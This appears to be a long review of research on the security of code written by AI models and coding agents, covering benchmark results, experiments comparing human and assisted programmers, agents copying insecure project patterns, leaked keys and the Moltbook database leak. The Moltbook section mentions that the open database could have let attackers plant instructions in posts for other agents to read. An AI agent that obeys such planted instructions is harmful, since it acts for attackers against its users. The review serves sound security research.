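*Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Kahn and Hastings, 2026) is a starker example of how a judge can determine the result. Kahn and Hastings had ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini write three office automation scripts each, then asked Claude Code to list up to five flaws in each script. It listed 45, the most allowed, and removing duplicates left 17 kinds of flaw, including dead code and a missing time limit on web requests. Kahn and Hastings conclude that every script had exploitable vulnerabilities and that the three chatbots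 were about equally insecure. The scripts may well have had serious problems, since Claude Code also reported ways to reach files outside the intended folder. But because it reached the five-flaw limit on every script, its counts can't show which chatbot's code had the fewest flaws.

### Code that works and is secure

*AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a study in which Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report gave four leading models 200 tasks from two established benchmarks. The models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Kabanov counted answers that both worked and lacked the flaw each task was designed to test. Security pass rates alone can make bad code look good, because a program that does nothing is hard to attack.

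Between 83% and 95% of the four models' answers passed the functional tests, whereas older models had managed only between 44% and 61%. But just 24% to 36% of the four models' answers passed the security tests as well, so most of the working answers still had the flaw.

This looks much worse than Veracode's results for similar models, in which GPT-5.5 scored 68% and Opus 4.8 scored 62%. However, the two tests use different tasks, and Kabanov's also requires the code to work. That requirement can explain only a small part of the difference, because at least 83% of the answers worked, so Kabanov's tasks or security checks must have been harder to pass.

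Checkmarx, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, paid for the study but said it had no influence on the tests or the conclusions. The joint rates are probably a better guide than Veracode's to what a developer gets from this kind of task, since developers wouldn't release the broken answers.

### Whether newer models do better

Newer models are much better at writing code that works, but the evidence on security is more mixed. In Veracode's tests, security pass rates stayed between about 45% and 55% for models released from 2023 to early 2026, while the share of code with correct syntax rose from about 50% to 95%. This is the best evidence for the view that models can improve at programming without writing safer code.

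The more recent results weaken that view. The July and October averages cover different sets of models (11 and 18), so Vonk rightly warns that the rise from 56% to 62% doesn't show that the same models improved. But models normally change little after release, so progress has to come from new ones. The greater risk is that Veracode happened to include more strong models in October. The weakest October models scored between 44% and 50%, no better than the weakest in July, so the higher average came from the rest of the list.

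Following individual companies is more informative. The October 2025 scores below come from Veracode, and the July 2026 score for Opus 4.8 comes from eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*.

| Company | October 2025 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 49% | Claude Opus 4.8: 62% | Claude Opus 5.5: 73% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 Mini: 72% | GPT-5.5: 68% | GPT-6-Sol: 73% |

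Anthropic's score rose by 24 points, or about 19 tasks, in a year. That rise is roughly three times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI's scores hardly moved, and the small dip in July could easily be noise. The best available score therefore stayed almost the same while Anthropic caught up.

OpenAI made most of its progress earlier, probably by having models reason before they answer. In October 2025, Veracode scored GPT-5 at 70% and GPT-5-chat, which didn't use this kind of reasoning, at 52%. But reasoning isn't enough by itself. Across all the models in Veracode's July 2026 comparison, those that reason averaged 56% and the others 51%. Size seems to matter even less. Large models averaged 53% in July and small ones 51%, and by October the averages were 55% and 51%.

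Blain and Noiseux also found uneven progress among older models. GPT-4.1 wrote vulnerable programs in 54.0% of cases, compared with 62.4% for the earlier GPT-4o. With 500 prompts per model, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But Llama 4 Scout, at 60.6%, did no better than the older Llama 3.3, at 58.4%.

The best recent models therefore seem to write safer code than most models did in 2025, although they still fail more than a quarter of Veracode's tasks. The reason Anthropic's models improved is unclear from Veracode's scores. If Anthropic trained them on secure code, the improvement supports Wysopal's prediction that AI companies could largely fix the problem once they tried. Otherwise, security may be improving along with general ability after all. Both explanations count against the claim by Veracode's chief technology officer that models will never understand security well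 enough.

All of these tests involve writing a single function or a short program. A coding agent working on a whole application can read the login form as well as the logging code, so it may be able to trace data that a short task leaves out. But it also has many more places to make a mistake.

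## How secure whole programs written by coding agents are

Coding agents now get most features working in tests on real software projects, but much of the working code contains the security flaw the researchers were looking for. In the main tests since 2025, about a fifth to a half of the leading agents' working programs were free of that flaw. Agents would probably write safer code on ordinary tasks, because the researchers mostly chose tasks in which human programmers had already made a dangerous mistake.

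These tests are closer to real work than Veracode's short tasks. The agent gets a real project, which may have hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and a description of a feature to write. It can read the project's files, run the program and revise its work. The researchers then run tests that the agent hasn't seen. Functional tests check whether the feature works, and security tests attack it, for instance by uploading a malicious file. The description usually doesn't mention security, because the researchers want to know what happens when a user asks for a feature and accepts the result without reading the code, known as "vibe coding".

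### Two ways to count secure programs

The joint pass rate counts only code that both works and passes the security tests, so it can be low because the agent writes insecure code or because it often fails to produce a working program. A developer who already has a working program needs to know what share of working programs are also secure.

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, an October 2026 study by Wu, Ge and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 wrote working code for 410 of 450 tasks. The code was also secure in 113 of those 410 tasks.

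```
joint pass rate                  = 113 / 450 = 25.1%
secure share of working programs = 113 / 410 = 27.6%
```

The other 297 working programs had the flaw. Dividing the joint pass rate by the functional pass rate gives the same share of secure programs (25.1 / 91.1 = 27.6%), which helps when a study publishes only those two rates.

The two figures can rank agents differently. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a lower joint rate than GLM-5.3 (18.0% versus 21.3%) because its code worked less often, but 24.5% of each agent's working programs were secure.

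### The Last Secure Code Benchmark

Wu's team, from the National University of Singapore and Alibaba, started from 150 real vulnerabilities. Of these, 115 have public CVE records. Five security experts recreated the other 35, all in Java, from flaws in their own companies' software. The set covers 24 kinds of flaw and seven languages: Java, C, C++, JavaScript, Python, PHP and Go.

The researchers turned each vulnerability into three tasks by deleting different amounts of the code around it. The agent had to rewrite the missing code from a description of what that code should do.

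- **Function:** only the functions that contained the flaw, 155 lines on average.
- **File:** the whole files that contained it, 1,782 lines on average.
- **Repository:** a large part of the project's source code, or all of it in small projects, 4,120 lines on average.

Many of the existing tests for these vulnerabilities were useless for grading because they searched the source code for certain words, so an agent could pass by writing the right comment. The experts rewrote the tests to attack the running program, and confirmed that the vulnerable code failed and the repaired code passed. The team also pasted the repair into the vulnerable code as comments, which don't affect how the program runs, and confirmed that this version still failed.

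Six models attempted every task once, without internet access. GPT-5.6-Sol ran in OpenAI's Codex and the others in Anthropic's Claude Code.

| Model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working programs | Vulnerabilities avoided in all three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% | 8.0% |
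| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% | 2.0% |

Fable leads GPT-5.6-Sol by only two tasks. Endor Labs, a security company, repeated part of its own similar test ten times and concluded that scores are uncertain by two or three percentage points. The top two models are therefore effectively tied, while Kimi-K3 is clearly behind. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests and drafted the task descriptions, but this probably gave it little advantage, since it ranked in the middle.

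Success on one task did not reliably predict success on another, even when both involved the same vulnerability. For 57 vulnerabilities, Fable produced working, secure code in at least one of the three tasks, but it succeeded in all three for only 18 of them.

### What separated the secure programs

One Java task involved a service that attaches storage drives by running a system command. The task description said what the command should do but not how to start it. Fable, GPT-5.6-Sol, GLM and DeepSeek passed the parts of the command to the operating system as a list, so a malicious folder name could not run as a command. Qwen and Kimi joined the parts into one line of text for the system to interpret, so an attacker could run a second command by adding it to the end of a folder name. All six versions passed the functional tests.

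Another task shows how little an agent's own testing can help. Kimi rebuilt a feature that imports settings from an uploaded archive. It wrote its own tests, found and fixed a problem with corrupted files, and eventually ran 33 checks, none of which used a malicious file. But its code read the settings with a parser that lets an uploaded file create arbitrary objects on the server, and all four of the researchers' attacks succeeded. Fable and GPT-5.6-Sol used the same library's safe parser.

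The kind of flaw mattered more than the choice of model. Across all six models, the code both worked and was secure in 34% of the tasks on memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list. The rate was 24% for injection flaws, 18% for access control, 2% for server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes the server fetch something it shouldn't, and under 1% for exposure of confidential information.

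Wu and colleagues attribute this to how each kind of flaw is prevented. A programmer can often prevent a memory error with a check in the same few lines of code, and good code tends to include such checks anyway. But good programming practice doesn't determine which customers may see which records. Somebody has to decide that, and the task descriptions left such rules out.

Some of the failures are debatable. In one task, the agents rebuilt a function that loads files for LocalAI, a program for running AI models. The official fix lets the function read only from the models folder. All six agents wrote versions that could read any file on the server, including the system's list of user accounts. The task description didn't specify which files were off limits, and the researchers had disabled the agents' tools for asking questions. A careful engineer would probably have suspected a problem,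 but might also have asked which files the function was allowed to read.

Agents sometimes did better with more freedom. GPT-5.6-Sol's joint rate rose from 20.0% on function tasks to 30.7% on repository tasks, even though its code worked less often. Wu and colleagues suggest that when an agent fills a small gap, the surrounding code can lead it to recreate the original design, including the flaw, whereas an agent that writes a whole module can choose its own design. DeepSeek's joint rate, however, fell from 22.7% to 16.0%, mainly because it completed far fewer of the larger tasks.

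### Earlier benchmarks

BaxBench, from early 2025, had the leading models of the time write the server side of small web applications from scratch, without the tools that an agent has. Expert-written attacks succeeded on around half of each model's correct programs, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of research on the quality of generated code.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark built from 186 repaired vulnerabilities in Python projects. For each one, the researchers took the version just before the repair, removed the feature that contained the flaw, and gave an agent an ordinary request for that feature. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro in three agent programs each. Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent, an open-source agent program, got the most features working. Only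 37.1% of Gemini 3 Pro's features worked, but 12.9% both worked and were secure, slightly more than for Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent.

One of the failures was in Django, a popular framework for building websites. The agent wrote a password-checking function that returned immediately when an account had no usable password. An attacker could learn which usernames exist by measuring the response times. Users would never notice this flaw, and a functional test wouldn't catch it because the function gives the right answer.

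Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) built SecureVibeBench, a set of 105 C and C++ tasks that all involve memory errors. They argue that SusVibes starts from the wrong point in a project's history, since a programmer may have introduced the flaw long before the version that someone repaired. They traced each flaw to the change that introduced it and gave the agent the project as it stood just before. To confirm they had the right change, they ran a known attack on the versions before and after it. Only 254 of almost 5,000 vulnerabilities passed this check, and later checks removed more than half of those. The agents used models including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

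The table compares leading results from the three benchmarks built on past vulnerabilities. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports the newer SusVibes scores, which are averages over three agent programs. The last column is the joint rate divided by the working rate.

| Benchmark and date | Model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working programs |
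|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureVibeBench, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.7% | 23.8% | 51% |
| SusVibes, December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| SusVibes, October 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 68.8% | 20.3% | 29% |
| SusVibes, October 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81.9% | 20.8% | 25% |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark, October 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 28% |

The first and last rows have nearly the same joint rate but very different secure shares. The benchmarks' choice of flaws probably explains much of the difference. SecureVibeBench tests only memory errors, which agents in the Last Secure Code Benchmark also avoided relatively often. In that benchmark's memory-error tasks, 44% of working programs were secure, close to Sonnet 4.5's 51% on SecureVibeBench.

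On SusVibes, newer models improved much more at making features work than at making them secure. The secure share rose only from 21% to between 25% and 29%. Kadam tested thirteen current models and reports that leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten SusVibes tasks. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4 was 45%, so this result also suggests slow progress.

Security tests can pass insecure code or fail secure code. Wu and colleagues found that a public SusVibes test for Django checks whether the code calls a particular protective function, so a safe solution that works differently might fail. Zhao's team had reviewed the tests by hand to remove such problems, but some may remain. Chen and colleagues did not count a program as secure if a static analyser raised a new warning about it. When they examined 120 flagged programs, about half of the warnings were false alarms,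 so the 51% may be a little too low.

### How existing code influences new code

Agents copy insecure coding practices from the project they work in. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with two experiments at ETH Zurich (*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, 2026). Both experiments kept the task the same and changed only the security of other code in the project.

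In the first experiment, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 each wrote web applications for 96 tasks. The project was either empty at the start or already contained up to five finished applications that the new one didn't need, in either secure or insecure versions. Compared with the empty project, insecure applications lowered the joint pass rate by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. With 288 attempts per model in each condition, changes this small could be chance for any single model, but all three models' rates fell with insecure applications and rose with secure ones.

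The second experiment found a much larger effect. Sun and colleagues chose 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a known memory error had occurred and where similar code existed elsewhere in the project. For each place, they made one version of the project with the necessary safety check in the similar code and one without it. Then they deleted the code at the original place and asked agents to rewrite it.

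With insecure examples in the project, the share of secure answers was 35.4 percentage points lower on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop of the five models, from 91% to 42%. Every model dropped by at least 25 points, including the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

In the kitchenware shop, an agent asked to add a supplier search page would look at the existing search page and copy its insecure query.

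The 35-point figure applies to code with a close precedent elsewhere in the project, which was the case for fewer than a third of the vulnerabilities that Sun and colleagues considered. They compared nearly opposite extremes, with no neutral version. They also counted an answer as successful if it compiled and withstood one known attack, without testing whether it did everything it should.

The agents often had the knowledge to avoid the mistake. When Sun and colleagues asked three of the models to review their own vulnerable code, the models identified the flaw in about 70% of cases. When asked separately why they had written the code that way, they cited existing code with a similar flaw in about 76% of cases. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the experiment independently shows that the existing code caused the mistake. The agents rarely warned about the flaw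 without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 did so most often, in 12% of its vulnerable answers, and three of the five models never did.

Unrelated flaws had little effect. For example, weak password storage in a neighbouring application didn't make an agent noticeably more likely to write code vulnerable to SQL injection. This suggests that agents copy specific patterns rather than writing less secure code in general.

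Sun and colleagues worry about a cycle in which each flaw a team accepts becomes an example for the next change. Their experiments cover only one step of that cycle, so its speed is unknown. The same mechanism can also help a team, because repairing old code makes an agent's new code safer.

### From past vulnerabilities to everyday work

A benchmark built from past vulnerabilities can't measure what share of an agent's everyday code is insecure. Each task comes from a place where a human programmer introduced a vulnerability, so the original human code would score zero on security. Wu and colleagues also favoured the hardest public cases, with large projects and fixes that changed many files and lines.

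Suppose the shop's agent makes 1,000 changes in a year, and 50 of them are as risky as these tasks. If three-quarters of those 50 contain a vulnerability, about 38 changes are vulnerable, which is less than 4% of the total rather than 75%. That would still be a serious problem for a small shop. The benchmarks don't measure how common such risky changes are.

Their creators still have good reasons for choosing these tasks. Zhao and colleagues argue that real mistakes are more representative than artificial ones of the traps programmers meet. Chen and colleagues want to learn whether an agent repeats a human's error in the same situation, which requires recreating that situation. A past vulnerability also comes with a known fix, and often a working attack, so researchers can check that their tests distinguish safe code from unsafe code. Attackers look for the weakest places in a program, so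 an agent's performance there matters more than its average performance.

Results for SQL injection show how much the choice of tasks matters. Models pass about 84% of Veracode's SQL injection tasks, but in the Last Secure Code Benchmark, only 24% of the working programs in SQL injection tasks were secure. The second figure is based on just eight vulnerabilities, but the gap is still large enough to take seriously. Those eight cases were probably harder than an ordinary search page. For instance, a parameterised query can't protect a page that lets customers choose the sort column, because databases accept values as parameters but not column names.

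Tests that build ordinary applications also find far less SQL injection. In December 2025, the security start-up Tenzai had Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit and Devin build three applications each. SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* reports 69 vulnerabilities across the 15 applications, but no exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting. According to a talk abstract from AppSec Day Israel, apparently about the same test, the agents consistently used parameterised queries. They often failed to sanitise user input, but the web frameworks made it harmless.

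The 69 vulnerabilities amount to between four and five per application. The original report, Ori David's *Bad Vibes* (January 2026), found between 13 and 16 per tool, according to xhack-net, a personal blog. That difference is too small to identify a safest tool, and David told Holmes and McLaughlin, in *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Coding Tools Produce Websites with Security Flaws*, that there was no real winner. Some of the flaws could let an attacker steal sensitive data or make a site send out money. Tenzai's count can't be converted into a pass rate, and it includes no comparison with human-written code. The tools have also changed a great deal in the past year.

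The kinds of flaw Tenzai found match the benchmarks better than its flaw rates do. The agents it tested handled flaws that have a standard fix well, but did badly on rules about who may do what. DryRun, another security company, found many logic and authorisation flaws in applications it had agents build, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*. Both companies sell security products, but Wu and colleagues found the same weakness using different methods. It is therefore reasonable to expect this weakness in everyday work, though how often it occurs there is uncertain.

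Benchmarks based on public code may also overstate the problem because models have memorized that code. In a sample of failed attempts, Wu and colleagues found that Fable and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including its vulnerability. Private software has no public original to copy. But a model may also have memorized the repaired version, which would make its benchmark score too high.

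Programs that pass security tests can also contain flaws the tests miss, because most tests look for only one known vulnerability. The static analyser that Chen and colleagues used flagged 16 kinds of possible flaw in the agents' code, compared with 11 among the original human vulnerabilities.

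## Generated code compared with human code, and in software people use

A vulnerability rate for generated code doesn't show whether a team would be safer writing the code itself. Pearce's team found flaws in about 40% of Copilot's suggestions in 2021. The next year, the software company Synopsys reported at least one vulnerability in 81% of the 2,049 codebases it had examined. Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022) mention both figures in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* The two percentages can't be compared directly, because a codebase may have a million lines and a suggestion only a few.

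Most studies that compare people and models on the same work have found only small or uncertain differences in how often flaws occur. Models have a clearer effect on how much working code people produce.

### Three early comparisons

Asare and colleagues tested Copilot on 153 known vulnerabilities that human programmers had introduced in C and C++ projects. For each one, they deleted the faulty code and everything after it, then let Copilot continue from there. Copilot repeated the original flaw in 51 cases (33%) and wrote the fix that programmers later made in 39 (25%). In the other 63 cases it wrote something else, and the researchers did not check whether that code was safe.

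One of the original programmers checked that a message contained the first of two required values but forgot to check for the second, while Copilot's code checked for both. However, Copilot never wrote the fix for flaws caused by missing input validation.

Asare and colleagues concluded that Copilot was not as bad as human developers. The design favours Copilot, though, because the study included only cases where the human had introduced a flaw, 153 in all. A second programmer working on the same code would surely have avoided some of those flaws too. The experiment shows that Copilot didn't simply repeat human mistakes, but a fair comparison would also need cases where the human wrote secure code.

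*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised experiment with 58 students. Each had two weeks to write 11 functions in C for a shopping list program, and half of them had an assistant, built on an early OpenAI model, that suggested code as they typed. Three of the researchers then spent 22 hours reading every submission together and marking the flaws.

Students with the assistant averaged 2.21 severe flaws per function that compiled, compared with 2.09 for those without it, but they did slightly better per line of code. Sandoval and colleagues had decided in advance to accept up to 10% more severe flaws per line, and their main test supported the conclusion that any increase was smaller than that. The assisted students had typed about 60% of their code themselves, and that part contained 63% of their flaws, so the model's suggestions were about as flawed as the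 students' own work.

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), the best-known of the early experiments, reached a more worrying result. The researchers gave 47 people, mostly students, five short security-related tasks. Everyone could search the web, and 33 of them could also use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, while the other 14 could not. The table shows the share of all answers that the researchers judged fully secure.

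| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number as text (C) | 21% | 14% |

The assisted group did worse on four of the five tasks, but the other group had only 14 people, so each person changes its score by about seven percentage points. Across all tasks, after adjusting for experience, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). One prominent result is also uncertain because the paper's text and table disagree. The text reports that 36% of the assisted group wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of the other group, but the table gives 21% for the other group.

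Perry and colleagues also found that people with the assistant were more confident that their answers were secure. Among them, those who trusted the assistant most tended to write the least secure code. On the file task, people with insecure answers rated their trust in the assistant at 4.0 on average, while people with secure answers rated it at 1.5.

### Why the early results disagree

The choice of tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. In Perry's Python and JavaScript tasks, security depended largely on choosing a good library or knowing a standard precaution, and the assistant often chose badly. People without it had to search the web, where they sometimes found documentation that warned them. Sandoval's C assignment gave students less to look up, and they made plenty of memory errors without an assistant. Perry's own C task also showed no clear harm from the assistant, which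 fits this explanation.

The studies also counted different things. Perry's team judged each answer as a whole, Sandoval's counted flaws per function and per line, and Asare's looked for one particular flaw per case. If a model wrote longer answers with the same number of flaws, its results would look unchanged by Perry's method and better per line by Sandoval's. All three studies used models from 2022 or earlier, so they are now mainly useful as examples of how to make the comparison.

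### Experiments with newer assistants

Two experiments published in 2026 used newer assistants and working developers. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, hired 44 freelance Java programmers. Each did one of two tasks with Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and the other without it. The tasks were to open an encrypted connection to a server and to let a desktop program read the number of unread messages in a user's Gmail account.

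None of the programs was fully secure, with or without Copilot, even though the researchers had told everyone they would assess security. For example, nobody's connection code checked that the server's certificate belonged to the server it was contacting, so an attacker with a valid certificate for another site could have impersonated the server.

Twenty of 22 people got the Gmail program working with Copilot, in an average of 23 minutes, compared with 10 of 22 without it, in an average of 62 minutes. All of the working programs had security flaws, so twice as many people produced a working but insecure program with Copilot as without it.

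Participants recognised that their solution was insecure in only eight of 44 cases without Copilot and three of 44 with it. The difference is in the same direction as Perry's finding about overconfidence, but Mousavi and colleagues found no statistically significant effect. Participants working without Copilot were also badly overconfident.

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment with 159 developers, most of them freelancers. The researchers assigned each developer to use no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version, and asked for a small Python web application with user accounts. They then checked the 138 working programs for five flaws.

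| Share of working programs with the flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Poor checking of input | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |

Almost everyone left the code open to cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended.

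The average security score, out of five, was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The differences were not statistically significant, though the gap between paid Gemini and no AI was close to significant (p = 0.065). More experienced programmers scored higher. The experiment doesn't prove that Gemini helped, but it also provides no evidence that an assistant makes ordinary developers' code less secure. The gains were mostly in password storage and SQL injection, which have well-known standard solutions.

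### Large comparisons without an assistant's user

Mahmud and colleagues compared human programs with programs that models wrote alone. They used 851 tasks from programming competitions, with 1,695 human solutions in C++ and 7,223 from three open models. They ran the programs with sanitizers, tools that check a program as it runs and report errors such as writing outside reserved memory. The sanitizers reported errors in 9.3% of the models' programs that compiled and 2.6% of the human ones. After the researchers adjusted for length and for how many tests each program passed, the odds of an error were still about twice as high for the models' programs.

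The human programs had an advantage because the competitions had already accepted them as correct, while the models' programs were first attempts. The models were also fairly small, and the team makes no claim about leading models.

A different tool, a model checker, gave the opposite result on the same tasks and programs. It uses logic to look for any input, within certain limits, that would cause an error. Among the programs it could decide, it found violations in 60% of the human ones and 57% of the models', and the adjusted odds of a violation were also lower for the models. It flagged mostly different programs from the sanitizers, perhaps partly because a competition's tests contain only some of the inputs the checker considers.

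*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* compared 787,562 functions from open-source projects with versions of each that models wrote from a description of the original. A scanner reported more security problems, and more severe ones, in the models' Python and Java than in the human code. In C, it reported more high-severity problems in the human code.

The models' functions were about half as long as the human ones. In C, they averaged 11 lines, compared with 26 for the human functions. The study suggests that the models left out error handling and input checks, so their functions often did less. A scanner that looks for dangerous lines may not notice a missing check, which would make the models' code look safer than it is. But if each version had one flaw, counting flaws per line would make the models' code look about twice as bad.

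None of these comparisons includes the best agents of late 2026. The same study did include a test of Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks, and about a third of them produced security warnings, but the tasks were chosen because they tend to cause problems. So far, the evidence doesn't show that using a model makes code much less secure or much more secure. These experiments support Ptacek's defence of generated code, that human code is bad too, reasonably well.

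### Flaws per line, per change and per month

Numbers make Wysopal's argument about speed easier to judge. Suppose the kitchenware shop's developers make 100 changes a month, two of which introduce a vulnerability. The shop then adopts a coding agent. Its developers make 200 changes a month, each twice as long as before, and the share of vulnerable changes stays the same.

| | Before the agent | With the agent |
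|---|---|---|
| Changes per month | 100 | 200 |
| Lines per change | 50 | 100 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Vulnerabilities per change | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Vulnerabilities per month | 2 | 4 |

A company selling the agent could truthfully say that it halved the density of flaws. A researcher who counted flaws per change would find no effect, and the person who repairs the flaws would have twice as much work. Before the agent, a shop that could repair three vulnerabilities a month kept up easily. With the agent, it falls behind by one a month and has 12 unrepaired vulnerabilities after a year.

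Sandoval's study of students shows the same effect on a small scale. The assisted group had only 6% more severe flaws per function, but it produced 204 functions that compiled, compared with 139 in the other group. In total, its code had 451 severe flaws, 56% more than the other group's 290.

The shop might accept more flaws and repair work each month if the extra changes are features that customers want, just as it would if it hired more programmers. The fair comparison is then with other ways of getting the same features. If most of the extra changes are of little use, the shop has taken on more risk for little benefit.

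A study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, suggests that the trade-off between speed and code quality can get worse over time. According to Kadam's summary, the projects developed much faster for a while, but that gain faded while the increases in scanner warnings and code complexity persisted. Scanner warnings include many harmless issues, so this is evidence about maintenance more than about attacks.

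### Tracing vulnerabilities to AI tools

Experiments can't show what reaches users, so some researchers have examined published code. *Securing AI-Generated Code* cites an analysis of 7,703 GitHub files that their developers attributed to AI tools, which found at least one detectable weakness in about 12% of them. An earlier study, which Mousavi's team describes, found weaknesses in about 30% of AI-written snippets on GitHub. Without comparable figures for human code, these results don't show whether AI made the projects less secure.

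The Vibe Security Radar, a project at the Georgia Institute of Technology, works backwards from known vulnerabilities. For each public record, such as a CVE, it looks for the change that fixed the flaw, then uses that to look for the earlier change that introduced it. It checks the earlier change for signs of an AI tool. Claude Code, for instance, normally adds a line naming itself as co-author, and some other agents submit changes from recognisable email addresses.

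The project attributed six CVEs to AI tools in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March. The true numbers are almost certainly higher, because much AI-written code carries no signature. A developer who accepts a suggestion in an editor, or copies code from a chat window, leaves nothing for the project to find, and anyone can delete the co-author line. The method also misses flaws that nobody has discovered yet, and it can't be used on most commercial software, which has no public code history.

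An error in the other direction is also possible, because a signature shows only that a tool took part in a change, and a person may have written the faulty line.

The rise from six to 35 is harder to interpret than the totals. More people were using agents that sign their changes, and more flaws of every kind were being found. Without knowing how many signed changes developers made each month, nobody can tell whether the typical change became more dangerous. The count also can't be used to rank the tools, because a tool that always signs its changes will look worse than one that never does.

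### Leaked credentials

Programs often need passwords or keys to use other services, and developers sometimes publish these by accident in their code. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding such leaks, reported in 2026 that 3.2% of public changes made with Claude Code contained a leaked password or key, compared with 1.5% of all public changes on GitHub.

This is one of the few figures from real projects with a baseline, though not a matched one. Changes made with an agent may be larger, which gives each one more chances to leak a key. They may also come more often from beginners, or from new projects that connect to many outside services. If agents' changes were typically twice as long, the leak rate per line would be about the same. But a leaked key is dangerous whatever the reason, and a team that adopts an agent should expect to find more leaked keys.

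People also leave secret keys exposed when they write code without AI help. In Mousavi's experiment, participants in both groups stored the Gmail program's secret key without protection, and many put it directly in the code.

### The Moltbook leak

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and talk to each other, opened in late January 2026 and attracted attention within days. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said that he hadn't written any of its code and that AI had built it from his design.

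Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz looked at the site as any visitor could. They found the address of its database and a key for connecting to it in the JavaScript that the site sent to every browser. Including them there was not in itself a mistake, because Moltbook used Supabase, a service that lets a browser query a database directly, and Supabase intends this kind of key to be public.

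The protection is supposed to come from row-level security, a set of rules inside the database about which rows each user may read or change. In the kitchenware shop, one rule would let customers read an order only if it is their own:

```
CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders
FOR SELECT USING (customer_id = auth.uid());
```

Moltbook's database had no such protection. Anyone with the public key could read and change the data in its tables. The tables held about 1.5 million tokens that agents used to log in, some 35,000 email addresses, and private messages, a few of which contained keys to other companies' services. With the tokens, an attacker could have posted as any agent on the site. An attacker could also have used this ordinary database flaw for prompt injection, by adding malicious instructions to existing posts for other agents to read.

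Wiz reported the problem on 31 January, and Moltbook fixed it within hours, though it took several attempts. The first fix protected some tables but left others open, and Wiz then found that outsiders could still edit posts.

For decades, human developers have made the same mistake of leaving databases open. But a developer who had set up the database by hand would at least have had to read about its access rules, while Schlicht could launch the site without doing so.

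### Scans of applications online

The same mistake had appeared in many other applications. In spring 2025, a researcher at Replit examined 1,645 applications built with a competing service, Lovable, which generates websites from plain-English requests. The researcher found that 170 of them (10%) exposed data because their row-level security was missing or inadequate. The flaw was recorded as CVE-2025-48757. Lovable disputes the record, arguing that customers are responsible for protecting their own applications' data.

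Escape, which sells automated security testing, scanned about 5,600 publicly available applications built with such services later that year. It reported more than 2,000 vulnerabilities, over 400 exposed keys and other secrets, and 175 cases of exposed personal data. That averages about one vulnerability for every three applications, but the share of applications with a vulnerability could be lower, since one application can have many.

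These scans show that many insecure AI-built applications are online and easy to find. They don't show how secure the same people's applications would have been without AI. Many of them wouldn't have built one, so a human baseline is hard to define. For a person whose address leaks, the relevant comparison may be with having no application at all.

### The record number of vulnerabilities in 2026

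Clubic (November 2026), in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, reports that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, more than double the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, attributes most of the increase to AI.

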